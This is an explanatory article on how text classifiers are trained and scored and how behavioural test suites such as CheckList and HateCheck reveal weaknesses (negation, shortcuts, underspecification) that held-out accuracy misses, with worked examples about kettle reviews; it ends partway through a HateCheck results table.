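# Behavioural testing of text classifiers with cases written by language models

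## How text classifiers are built, scored and tested

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms use them to find hateful posts, and shops use them to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on texts they kept out of training. Behavioural testing adds a check with short texts, each aimed at one thing the classifier should handle, such as the word "not". Testers compare the classifier's output for each text with the answer a reader would give. At first people wrote all of these texts, but more recently researchers have had large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, write them.

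A shop wants a program that marks product reviews as positive or negative. One review, invented as an example, reads "The kettle looks good but it leaks, and I want a refund." The correct label is negative.

### Training, validation and test data

The program learns from reviews already labelled with the right answer. Labels for product reviews are easy to get because customers leave star ratings. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) labelled Amazon reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and dropped the three-star reviews. Each label applies to the whole review, so a two-star review can still contain a sentence of praise.

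The developer divides the labelled reviews into three parts. The developer uses the training set to fit the classifier's internal numbers and the validation set to compare versions of the classifier, such as ones trained for different lengths of time. The test set stays untouched until the developer has picked a final version. Li and colleagues split their reviews by date, with 32,847 for training (up to April 2014), 7,016 for validation (the rest of 2014) and 7,030 for testing (January to August 2015). Many developers split at random instead. A split by date is a little closer to real use, because a shop always applies its classifier to reviews newer than those it was trained on.

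Training, validation and test data are kept separate because a classifier can score very well on its training reviews by learning coincidences in them, such as the name of a product that happened to get bad reviews that year. Picking the best of twenty versions on the validation set also slightly overstates how good that version is, so the final score comes from data that played no part in the choice.

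Held-out test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on labelled texts that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. If a classifier gets 6,300 of 7,000 test reviews from a shop right, its held-out accuracy is 90%. This number estimates the chance that the classifier will be right about a new review from the same source. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test reviews. Here that is 0.36 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 89.3% and 90.7%. If the shop starts selling in another country, or its customers begin to write differently, the new reviews differ from the training data (a distribution shift), and the estimate no longer applies to them.

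Accuracy can also be misleading when one category is rare, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their standard textbook. If nine reviews in ten are positive, a program that marks everything positive scores 90% but misses every complaint. Li and colleagues removed surplus positive reviews until the two classes were about equal in size, which would lower such a program's score to about 50%. However, accuracy is then measured on an even mix of praise and complaints rather than the mix the shop receives. Other researchers keep the natural mix and report precision (the share of reviews marked negative that really are negative) and recall (the share of negative reviews that the program marked negative), or F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

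### TF-IDF and logistic regression

A classifier works on numbers, so the developer first has to turn the kettle review into some. The simplest way is to count its words and ignore their order. Plain counts give too much room to words like "the", and TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the weight of a word t in a text d as

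tf-idf(t, d) = (1 + log₁₀ count(t, d)) × log₁₀(N / df(t))

where count(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of those texts that contain the word. A word absent from the text gets weight 0. Suppose the training set has 10,000 reviews, and "the" occurs in all of them, "good" in 1,000 and "refund" in 100. In the kettle review, where "good" and "refund" each occur once, "good" gets weight 1 and "refund" gets 2. The weight of "the" is 0 however often it occurs. Repetition counts for less and less: ten uses of "refund" would raise its weight only to 4.

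Software often uses a different formula from the textbook one. By default, *TfidfTransformer* in the widely used Python library scikit-learn multiplies the plain count by ln[(1 + N)/(1 + df(t))] + 1 and then scales each text's list of weights to length 1. Before scaling, the three words would get 1.0, 3.3 and 5.6, so "the" keeps some influence. Two papers that report using TF-IDF may therefore have given their classifiers rather different numbers.

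A developer can also add two-word sequences as features, so that "not good" gets its own weight, or use runs of characters, as *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) does. With only single words as features, the classifier has no information about word order.

Logistic regression turns these weights into a probability. It has one coefficient w for each feature x, plus a constant b, and computes

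z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula converts any z to a number between 0 and 1. If "good" has a coefficient of 1.5, "refund" has −1.2, the other words in the kettle review have 0 and the constant is 0.2, then z = 1.5 × 1 − 1.2 × 2 + 0.2 = −0.7. The probability of a positive review is 0.33, which is below 0.5, so the program marks the review negative.

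The coefficients are set in training. They start at zero, and the procedure goes through the labelled reviews and adjusts each coefficient by a small step proportional to (P − y) × x, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. For the kettle review, P − y is 0.33. With a step size of 0.1, the coefficient of "refund" drops from −1.2 to about −1.27. The coefficient of "good" also drops, from 1.5 to about 1.47, because the word appeared in a negative review. Over thousands of reviews, these changes largely cancel for words that occur equally in both classes and add up for words that occur more often in one. The procedure does not distinguish words that express an opinion from words that only tend to appear alongside it.

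Linear classifiers on TF-IDF features need about as little computation as any classifier in common use. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) reports that they take less than a millisecond per record on a laptop CPU. At that rate, classifying a million reviews takes under 17 minutes.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees can take the same TF-IDF weights as input and combine them differently. A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons that ends in a score. One small tree might give −0.9 if the weight of "refund" is above zero and +0.1 otherwise. A single tree this small is a poor classifier, so boosting adds up the scores of many. After each tree, the training procedure calculates how far the current probability is from the label of every training review, grows the next tree to predict those errors, and adds a fraction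 of its output to the running total. The same squeezing formula as in logistic regression then converts the total into a probability.

For the kettle review, the "refund" tree could contribute −0.9. A second tree could check for "good" and then for "but", and contribute +0.2 because both are present. The total is −0.7 and the probability is again 0.33. The amount the second tree adds for "good" depends on which other words occur in the review, which is not possible in logistic regression on single words. The tree still has no access to word order, so if a review contains "not" and "good", it cannot determine whether the "not" belongs to the "good".

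XGBoost and LightGBM are two common implementations of gradient-boosted trees. To classify a review, the program follows one path through each tree, so a hundred trees with about six comparisons per path need about 600 in total. An ordinary processor handles that easily, and the amount of computation is much closer to that of logistic regression than to that of a neural network. Training is slower than for logistic regression because growing each tree means searching thousands of word features for useful places to branch.

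### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a neural network that takes the text in its original order. The best-known one for classification is BERT. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes it in detail. BERT first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It accepts at most 512 tokens, so developers commonly cut off the rest of a longer review. Each token becomes a list of 768 numbers, and twelve layers of computation revise that list using the tokens on both sides. The numbers for "good" therefore differ between "looks good but it leaks" and "looks good and works".

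Training has two stages. In pretraining, which needs no labels, BERT's developers ran it over about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the network until it predicted the originals well. In fine-tuning, the shop's developer continues training with labelled reviews. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's 768 final numbers represent the whole text. A small added layer turns them into one score for positive and one for negative, and then into probabilities. This last step is a form of logistic regression that uses features the network computes from the whole text in place of word weights. Fine-tuning sets the coefficients of the added layer and usually also adjusts the pretrained network slightly.

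DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with half as many layers. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, started it from a copy of every second BERT layer, then trained it to predict hidden words and to reproduce BERT's probabilities. It has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. On a server CPU, handling one input at a time, it processed a standard set of sentence pairs in 410 seconds, while BERT took 668.

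Transformers of this size usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) measured 12 minutes for 10,000 survey responses with a classifier based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on a T4, a modest data-centre GPU. This works out to 72 milliseconds per response, or 20 hours for a million. Published comparisons between the methods vary considerably. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that TF-IDF with logistic regression costs orders of magnitude less than a fine-tuned network, while *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025) cites slowdowns of 1.5 to 31.1 times from TF-IDF to text features that depend on context. Hardware and text length probably account for part of the variation. For a shop with a few hundred reviews a day, neither processing time nor cost is likely to matter much.

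### Behavioural tests and the accuracy gap

The three kinds of classifier work very differently inside, but all of them take in a text and output a label with a probability. Behavioural tests use only these inputs and outputs. The idea comes from software engineering, where black-box testing means checking a program's outputs for chosen inputs without knowing its internal structure. A behavioural test suite is a set of labelled or paired texts, each written to check one stated behaviour. The kind of thing being tested, such as negation or quoted speech, is called a capability, or a functionality in studies of hate speech detection.

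Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a testing method under the name CheckList, gave the three usual types of test their names. For the kettle shop they could look like this:

| Type of test | Text or pair of texts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | "This kettle is not good." | Negative |
| Invariance test | "The kettle I ordered to Leeds arrived cracked." / "The kettle I ordered to Denver arrived cracked." | The same label for both |
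| Directional test | "The kettle boils fast." / "The kettle boils fast. I want a refund." | The probability of positive does not rise |

A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple labelled examples that check one capability, so in practice it would include dozens of sentences like the one in the table. It is based on the unit test, which checks one small part of a program. Invariance and directional tests are based on metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's output changes when the input changes in a known way. They need no labels, only an expectation about how the two outputs relate, so a developer can make them from any set of reviews. But a classifier that wrongly marks both cracked-kettle reviews as positive still passes the invariance test. Directional tests often allow small changes in the wrong direction. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, counted a failure only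 when the score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1.

A developer can get such cases from an LLM by giving it a real review, a definition of an MFT and a worked example, then asking for several one-sentence customer reviews, each about a single point from the original. The LLM that writes the cases is called the generator. The label for each case comes from the original review, another request to an LLM or a human reader.

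Suite accuracy is the share of correct predictions on a behavioural test suite, and the failure rate is 100% minus that share. The accuracy gap is held-out test accuracy minus suite accuracy, in percentage points. If the shop's classifier scores 90% on held-out reviews and gets 164 of 200 test cases right, its suite accuracy is 82% and its gap is 8 points. With only 200 cases, the same standard-error formula gives a plausible range of about 3 to 13 points for the gap, even if the cases are independent.

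The two accuracies also weight cases differently. Held-out reviews appear in the proportions customers write them, whereas whoever writes a suite decides how many cases test each capability. Adding fifty negation cases could widen the gap between the two accuracies for a classifier that handles negation badly, even though the classifier has not changed. The size of a gap therefore means little unless the suite is known, and comparing gaps between classifiers requires testing each on the same suite and the same held-out reviews.

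## Why a held-out sample can miss a weakness: the theory

Held-out accuracy is a weighted average. If the texts from a source fall into several kinds, such as reviews with and without a negation, then

accuracy = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₖaₖ

where f is the share of texts that belong to a kind and a is the classifier's accuracy on that kind. Suppose that 2% of a shop's reviews contain a negation, that the classifier gets 10% of these right, and that it gets 95% of the other reviews right. Its held-out accuracy is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.933, or 93.3%. On a suite made half of such negations and half of ordinary reviews, the same classifier scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525, or 52.5%.

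The 40.8-point gap comes entirely from the change in shares. A developer who sees only the 93.3% cannot tell this classifier from one that gets 93.3% of every kind right. Raising accuracy on negations from 10% to 95% would also raise held-out accuracy by only 1.7 points. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) say in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* that a large and diverse held-out set may measure average performance well but leaves out the worst case.

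Real data show a milder version of this. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, counted negations in SST-2, a widely used set of sentences from film reviews. They found negations in 16% of the sentences, compared with 23% to 30% in general English. They then read the 263 validation sentences with a negation and called the negation important if removing it would change the correct label. In 63% of the sentences it was unimportant, as with "unrelenting" in a sentence that is plainly negative anyway. A RoBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on sentences without negation and 0.93 on sentences with it, so negation seemed to make little difference. On the sentences with important negations, however, F1 was 0.86. That last figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from only about 97 sentences.

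### Rare phenomena and small samples

Scoring each kind of text in the held-out set separately doesn't solve the problem for rare kinds, because the set contains too few examples of them. A phenomenon that occurs in 0.5% of texts appears about 35 times in a test set of 7,030 reviews, the size that Li and colleagues used. If the classifier gets about half of the 35 right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/35), or 8.5 percentage points, and the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 33% and 67%.

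Narrowing the range to 5 percentage points either way takes about 385 cases. If the phenomenon occurs in 0.5% of reviews, the developer would need about 77,000 labelled reviews to collect that many, and would also have to find them among the rest, whereas someone writing a test suite can write the 385 cases directly. For rarer phenomena, the held-out set may contain no examples. If something occurs once in 10,000 reviews, a test set of 7,030 has about a 50% chance of containing no example of it.

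### Shortcuts

More held-out data from the same source would eventually solve the problem of small samples, but it would not reveal shortcuts, because they work on that data too.

In this example, a shop sells an excellent steel kettle and a poor plastic one, and customers write only four kinds of review. The table gives the number of training reviews of each kind. The held-out reviews have the same proportions.

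| Opinion | Correct label | About the steel kettle | About the plastic kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is good" | Positive | 250 | 0 |
| "is not bad" | Positive | 250 | 0 |
| "is bad" | Negative | 0 | 250 |
| "is not good" | Negative | 0 | 250 |

The intended rule is that a review is positive if it contains "good" without "not", or "bad" with "not". A simpler rule is that "steel" means positive and "plastic" means negative. Both rules classify all the training and held-out reviews correctly. On a suite that pairs each of the four opinions with both kettles, the intended rule still scores 100%, but the simpler rule scores 50%. For example, it marks "The plastic kettle is good" as negative.

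Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data from the training source but fail on data that differ systematically from it. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the positions no longer matched the shapes. Three rules fitted the original pictures: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures with the same arrangement could have shown which rule the network was using. Similarly, when a developer splits reviews at random, any coincidence in the training reviews also ends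 up in the held-out reviews.

The training procedure helps explain why a classifier learns the simpler rule and keeps it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (December 2025) points out that a classifier can use the shortcut to fit most examples confidently, after which those examples do little to make it learn anything else. In logistic regression, each training step is proportional to P − y, which starts at −0.5 for a positive review. Once the word "steel" has pushed the probability to 0.99, the difference is −0.01, so the review has one fiftieth of its initial influence on the coefficients.

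LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a problem with the same structure as the kettle reviews. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, just as the label of a kettle review depends on "good" or "bad" together with "not". The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. They proved that when a two-layer neural network is trained for as long as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut, its accuracy tends, as d grows, to 100% on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and to 0% on examples where it gives the wrong one.

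Early in training, both the shortcut and the true rule gain strength exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that grows with √d. Once the network confidently classifies most examples, the true rule almost stops gaining strength. The proof requires counterexamples to be very rare, with their fraction λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified network with a single neuron, in which the true rule gains strength at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). That rate is 0.40 if 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 if 1% do, so the true rule takes over roughly four times sooner at 10%. In simulations with enough counterexamples, the full network learned the true rule but also kept the shortcut.

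These results concern small networks that start from random values. A pretrained transformer has already processed a great deal of text containing "not good", so it may start much closer to the true rule. The theory still makes it plausible that a classifier could fail on negation even when its training data contain some negations.

### Which correlations count as shortcuts

The material clearly should not decide the label in the kettle data, but the case is less clear for ordinary words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task, because context can always reverse the word's effect. For example, "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a classifier that relies on the word alone has learned how often people use it in praise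 rather than how sentences express praise.

They also show why collecting more data does not remove such a correlation. Suppose that a word would appear equally often in positive and negative texts, but whoever collects the data discards a share r of the negative texts that contain it. For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive texts among those with the word is

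P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5 this is 67%, whether the dataset has a thousand texts or a million. A larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect, and the held-out part has the same imbalance.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition covers too much. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews to show that every word is uninformative only under very unusual conditions. For instance, negation has to appear in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the strict definition from single words to some combinations of words, which could make "not good" a suspect feature. Eisenstein instead proposes a causal test of whether the correct label would change if someone replaced the word. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing"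 changes whether a review is favourable, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not, even if most pizza reviews are favourable.

Under both definitions, "steel" is a shortcut in the kettle reviews, because it predicts the label perfectly although swapping it for "plastic" never changes the correct answer. "Good" is not a shortcut there under either definition, because it appears in 250 positive and 250 negative reviews and so predicts nothing on its own, while swapping it for "bad" always reverses the correct label. The definitions disagree about ordinary reviews, in which "good" is more common in praise than in complaints. Gardner and colleagues would call that correlation spurious, but it is legitimate by Eisenstein's causal question, because the word affects the correct label. Eisenstein's question is more useful for writing tests, because it is also the question behind an invariance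 test. Answering it requires knowledge of the task, which the data alone cannot supply. Finding that a classifier has some shortcut reveals little, because Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) proved in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that, under their definition, every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one, provided that the task has a feature that always gives the correct label.

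### Underspecification

Two rules fit the kettle data with equal held-out accuracy, and nothing in the data favours the intended one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers with about the same held-out accuracy. These classifiers may behave very differently on other inputs. Which one the developer gets depends on choices that seem unimportant, such as the random numbers used at the start of training.

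This can happen even in logistic regression. Suppose that "refund" and "return" always occur together in the training reviews, once each, and both have a TF-IDF weight of 2. Only the sum of their coefficients then affects the predictions for those reviews. If the best sum is −1.2, one classifier could have a coefficient of −1.2 for "refund" and 0 for "return", and another could have the reverse. They would give identical probabilities for every training review, and for every held-out review in which the two words also occur together. But they would disagree on a review that says "I want a refund". With a constant of 0.2 and all other coefficients at 0, the first classifier computes z = −2.2 and a probability of 0.10 that the review is positive. The second computes z = 0.2 and a probability of 0.55, so it marks the review positive. Training changes the two coefficients by equal amounts, so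 their starting values determine how the sum is divided between them. If both start at zero, they end at −0.6 each, which gives a probability of 0.27.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so a developer has to choose one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 models with different choices. The models had similar errors on held-out data from British participants, but their errors varied much more on data from non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, so a model's error on the first set was a poor guide to its error on the second. The team also retrained neural networks, changing only the random seed, and found that networks with equal held-out accuracy could perform differently on other tests.

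Two equally accurate classifiers can make different predictions even on the held-out data. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) studies groups of equally accurate models whose individual predictions differ. In a task with two labels, two classifiers with 93.3% accuracy can disagree on up to 13.4% of the held-out texts, which happens when they have no errors in common.

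D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another kind of failure, which they call structural. Suppose that some customers write only "Well, what can I say about this steel kettle". The material then gives real information about the likely star rating, and the classifier with the highest possible held-out accuracy has to use it. Every well-trained classifier would have that defect, and removing it would lower held-out accuracy. If the problem is underspecification, a classifier without the defect can have the same held-out accuracy, and the developer only needs a way to recognise it. This is the strongest theoretical case for a behavioural suite, because held-out accuracy can't be used to tell the two classifiers apart. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (September 2026) formalises the idea for causal models by looking for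 the smallest change to the observed situation on which two candidates disagree. For the two kettle rules, swapping "steel" for "plastic" would be enough.

### When a gap is a weakness

Held-out accuracy is still an unbiased estimate of how often the classifier will be right on texts drawn at random from the same source. The classifier that fails on 90% of negations does get 93.3% of the shop's reviews right. If the mix of reviews stays the same and all errors are equally serious, the shop should prefer it to a classifier that handles negation perfectly but scores 92% overall. Gardner and colleagues also accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately.

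A low score on a suite can also result from the choice of cases. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that for any model that makes errors, one can build a test set on which it scores zero. The classifier with 93.3% accuracy makes about 471 errors on 7,030 reviews, so it would score 0% on a suite made of those 471. Careful human readers could also score zero on a suitable set, because they sometimes disagree with the majority label. Bowman criticises test sets made of cases chosen because a particular model fails on them. A suite written from a list of capabilities is different, but it becomes more like those test sets if the writers keep adding cases wherever they see failures.

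A gap therefore shows a practical weakness only if the tested inputs matter in use. They may matter because they become more common. If negations rose from 2% to 10% of reviews, the example classifier's accuracy would fall from 93.3% to 86.5%. Errors on them may also do more harm than other errors, for instance if the shop uses the classifier to find safety complaints and it marks "The kettle does not switch off" as positive. The suite's accuracy figure doesn't measure how common these inputs are in use or how much harm the errors do.

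### Three parts of a gap

Even when the inputs matter, the whole gap need not come from the phenomenon that the suite is supposed to test. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to split a drop in performance between two data sources. Let P be the original source, Q the new one, and S a mix of inputs that are common in both. Let a_P(x) be the classifier's expected accuracy on input x when the label comes from P, and a_Q(x) the same for Q. Written for accuracy, their split is

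gap = (E_P[a_P] − E_S[a_P]) + E_S[a_P − a_Q] + (E_S[a_Q] − E_Q[a_Q])

where E is the average over the inputs of the source in its subscript. The first term is large if the new source has more of the familiar inputs that were already difficult. The second measures the effect of a change in the labels that the same inputs receive. The third is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the original source. A simpler method, which *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (June 2025) takes as its starting point, has only two terms, one for changed inputs and one for changed labels.

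For a test suite, these terms suggest three causes: the phenomenon is difficult, the test cases differ from ordinary reviews in style or length, or some of the stated labels are wrong. The match is loose because a phenomenon such as negation can be both difficult and rare. The method is also hard to apply directly, because it estimates S by training a program to tell the two sources apart and giving more weight to inputs whose source it cannot predict confidently. If the test cases are single sentences and most reviews are much longer, the program may separate them by length alone, leaving almost no inputs to compare.

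A tester can get a similar split by making two extra measurements. One is accuracy on a control set of correctly labelled texts in the same style as the suite but without the phenomenon, such as "This kettle is good" for a suite about negation. The other is accuracy on the suite after a careful reader has corrected its labels. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Test data | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
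|---|---|---|
| Held-out reviews | 93.3% | |
| Short control sentences | 90.0% | 3.3 points, from style and length |
| Suite with corrected labels | 75.0% | 15.0 points, from the phenomenon |
| Suite with its original labels | 72.0% | 3.0 points, from wrong labels |

Only 15 of the 21.3 points in the gap are evidence of trouble with negation. Any part of the gap can also be less than zero. For example, short sentences may be easier to classify than full reviews. When Li and colleagues plotted numerical representations of their generated cases, the positive and negative cases formed clearly separate groups, while the original reviews were mixed together. A gap of zero could therefore hide a weakness if the simpler style made up for it. Wrong labels usually lower a good classifier's score, but they can also make a mistake count as correct.

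The split depends on the order of the steps. If a classifier handles both short sentences and negations in long reviews well, but fails on short sentences with a negation, the whole failure appears in the table under the phenomenon. To find out whether length contributes, the tester would have to add the same negations to full-length reviews and measure accuracy on those.

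## Experiments with test cases written by people

The accuracies in the kettle examples are invented, but researchers have measured the same kind of gap in real classifiers. Most later work follows the pattern set by two test suites, CheckList and HateCheck. Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on sentiment classifiers and two other kinds of language software. HateCheck is for testing hate speech detectors.

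### The grid and the templates

In CheckList, testers start with a grid whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are the three test types, and they write tests for as many cells as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, named entities such as places, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The pair of reviews about kettles sent to Leeds and Denver, for example, belongs in the cell for invariance tests of named entities.

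To get many cases from one idea, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot. With 5 negations, 8 verbs and 20 nouns, the software produces all 800 combinations. The tester can also leave a blank, as in "I really ___ the flight", and use the language model RoBERTa to suggest words for it. The suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists. So a language model was already supplying some of the words in 2020, although people wrote the templates.

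The 800 sentences share one structure, so a classifier that fails on one of them will probably fail on many others. They therefore provide much less evidence than 800 sentences written separately, and the usual standard-error formula makes the failure rate look more precise than it is.

### Five sentiment classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Most of the test sentences are about airlines. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

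| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment word | "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation far from the positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
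| Opinion that changed over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Location swapped in a tweet | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added to a tweet | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The first row is a control. BERT and RoBERTa learned from film reviews, but they made almost no mistakes on short airline sentences with a plain sentiment word. The negation itself therefore probably caused their failures, rather than the change of topic or the short sentences. On "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the tests accept both positive and neutral as correct, so a program that picked one of the three labels at random would fail a third of the time. A failure rate of 100% means that the classifier consistently follows the word "awful".

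This would have been hard to predict from held-out accuracy. BERT classified 92.7% of the SST-2 validation sentences correctly and RoBERTa 94.8%. On the 18% of those sentences that contain a negation, their accuracy was 91.5% and 93.9%. The two classifiers differ by about two points on both measures, but BERT failed on 84.8% of the test cases with a negation at the end and RoBERTa on 7.2%.

Some of the high failure rates arose because the tests required a category that the training data did not have. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft," but it had been trained only on positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of the positive label lay between one third and two thirds.

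They also tested BERT and RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, a different task. BERT's held-out accuracy was 91.1% and RoBERTa's was 91.3%. One test pairs a question about someone's life before becoming an agent with the same question about their life afterwards. BERT wrongly labelled every such pair as duplicates, while RoBERTa made no errors. On pairs that do mean the same thing, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", RoBERTa failed 98.6% of the time and BERT 65.8%. Neither classifier was better on every test, so an average over the whole suite would hide most of the difference between them.

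### Whether the method helps testers

Researchers who design a test method may be unusually good at using it, so Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies with other people. In the first, the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service spent about five hours with CheckList. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and years of customer complaints. Its members thought of about 30 tests, and the researchers helped them implement about 20. Some tests were new to the researchers too, such as those for hashtags like "#IHateYou" and for implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about. The paper gives neither the size of the team nor a count of the bugs, so this study is closer to a favourable report from users than to a measurement of how well CheckList works.

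The second study was an experiment in which eighteen people with some training in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test the BERT classifier for duplicate questions. Six got no help, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list together with the template software. They wrote only MFTs. The table shows averages per person.

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
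|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, which could have favoured the groups that put in more effort, but a second rater arrived at nearly the same totals. Most of the benefit came from the list, which raised the number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates added only 0.7, which is small compared with the reported spread of 1.7 in one group and 0.9 in the other. With six people per group, the study is too small to show whether templates help testers find more bugs. The results do suggest that a tester with little time should start by writing down what the classifier ought to handle.

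### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HATECHECK*, took more care over which capabilities to test. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. From this they identified 59 candidate functionalities and kept 29. They dropped those that need context beyond a single English text and those where people disagree about what counts as hateful, such as humour.

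Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts, each a small edit of a hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Most cases come from 460 templates, which the researchers filled with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people.

Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five reading each case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 22 of the 3,901 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these cases and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

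They tested two BERT classifiers, fine-tuned on different collections of labelled tweets, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The BERT classifiers were 91.5% and 92.9% accurate on held-out tweets. Only 5.8% and 5.0% of the tweets were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored higher, at 94.2% and 95.0%. The classifiers' macro F1 scores, which average the F1 of the hateful and non-hateful classes with equal weight, were 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100.

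The next table gives accuracy on HateCheck in per cent. The first BERT classifier learned from 24,783 tweets and the second from 99,996.

| Cases | Correct label | Number | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion about a group | Hateful | 140 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 140 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
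| Harmless profanity | Non-hateful | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | Non-hateful | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
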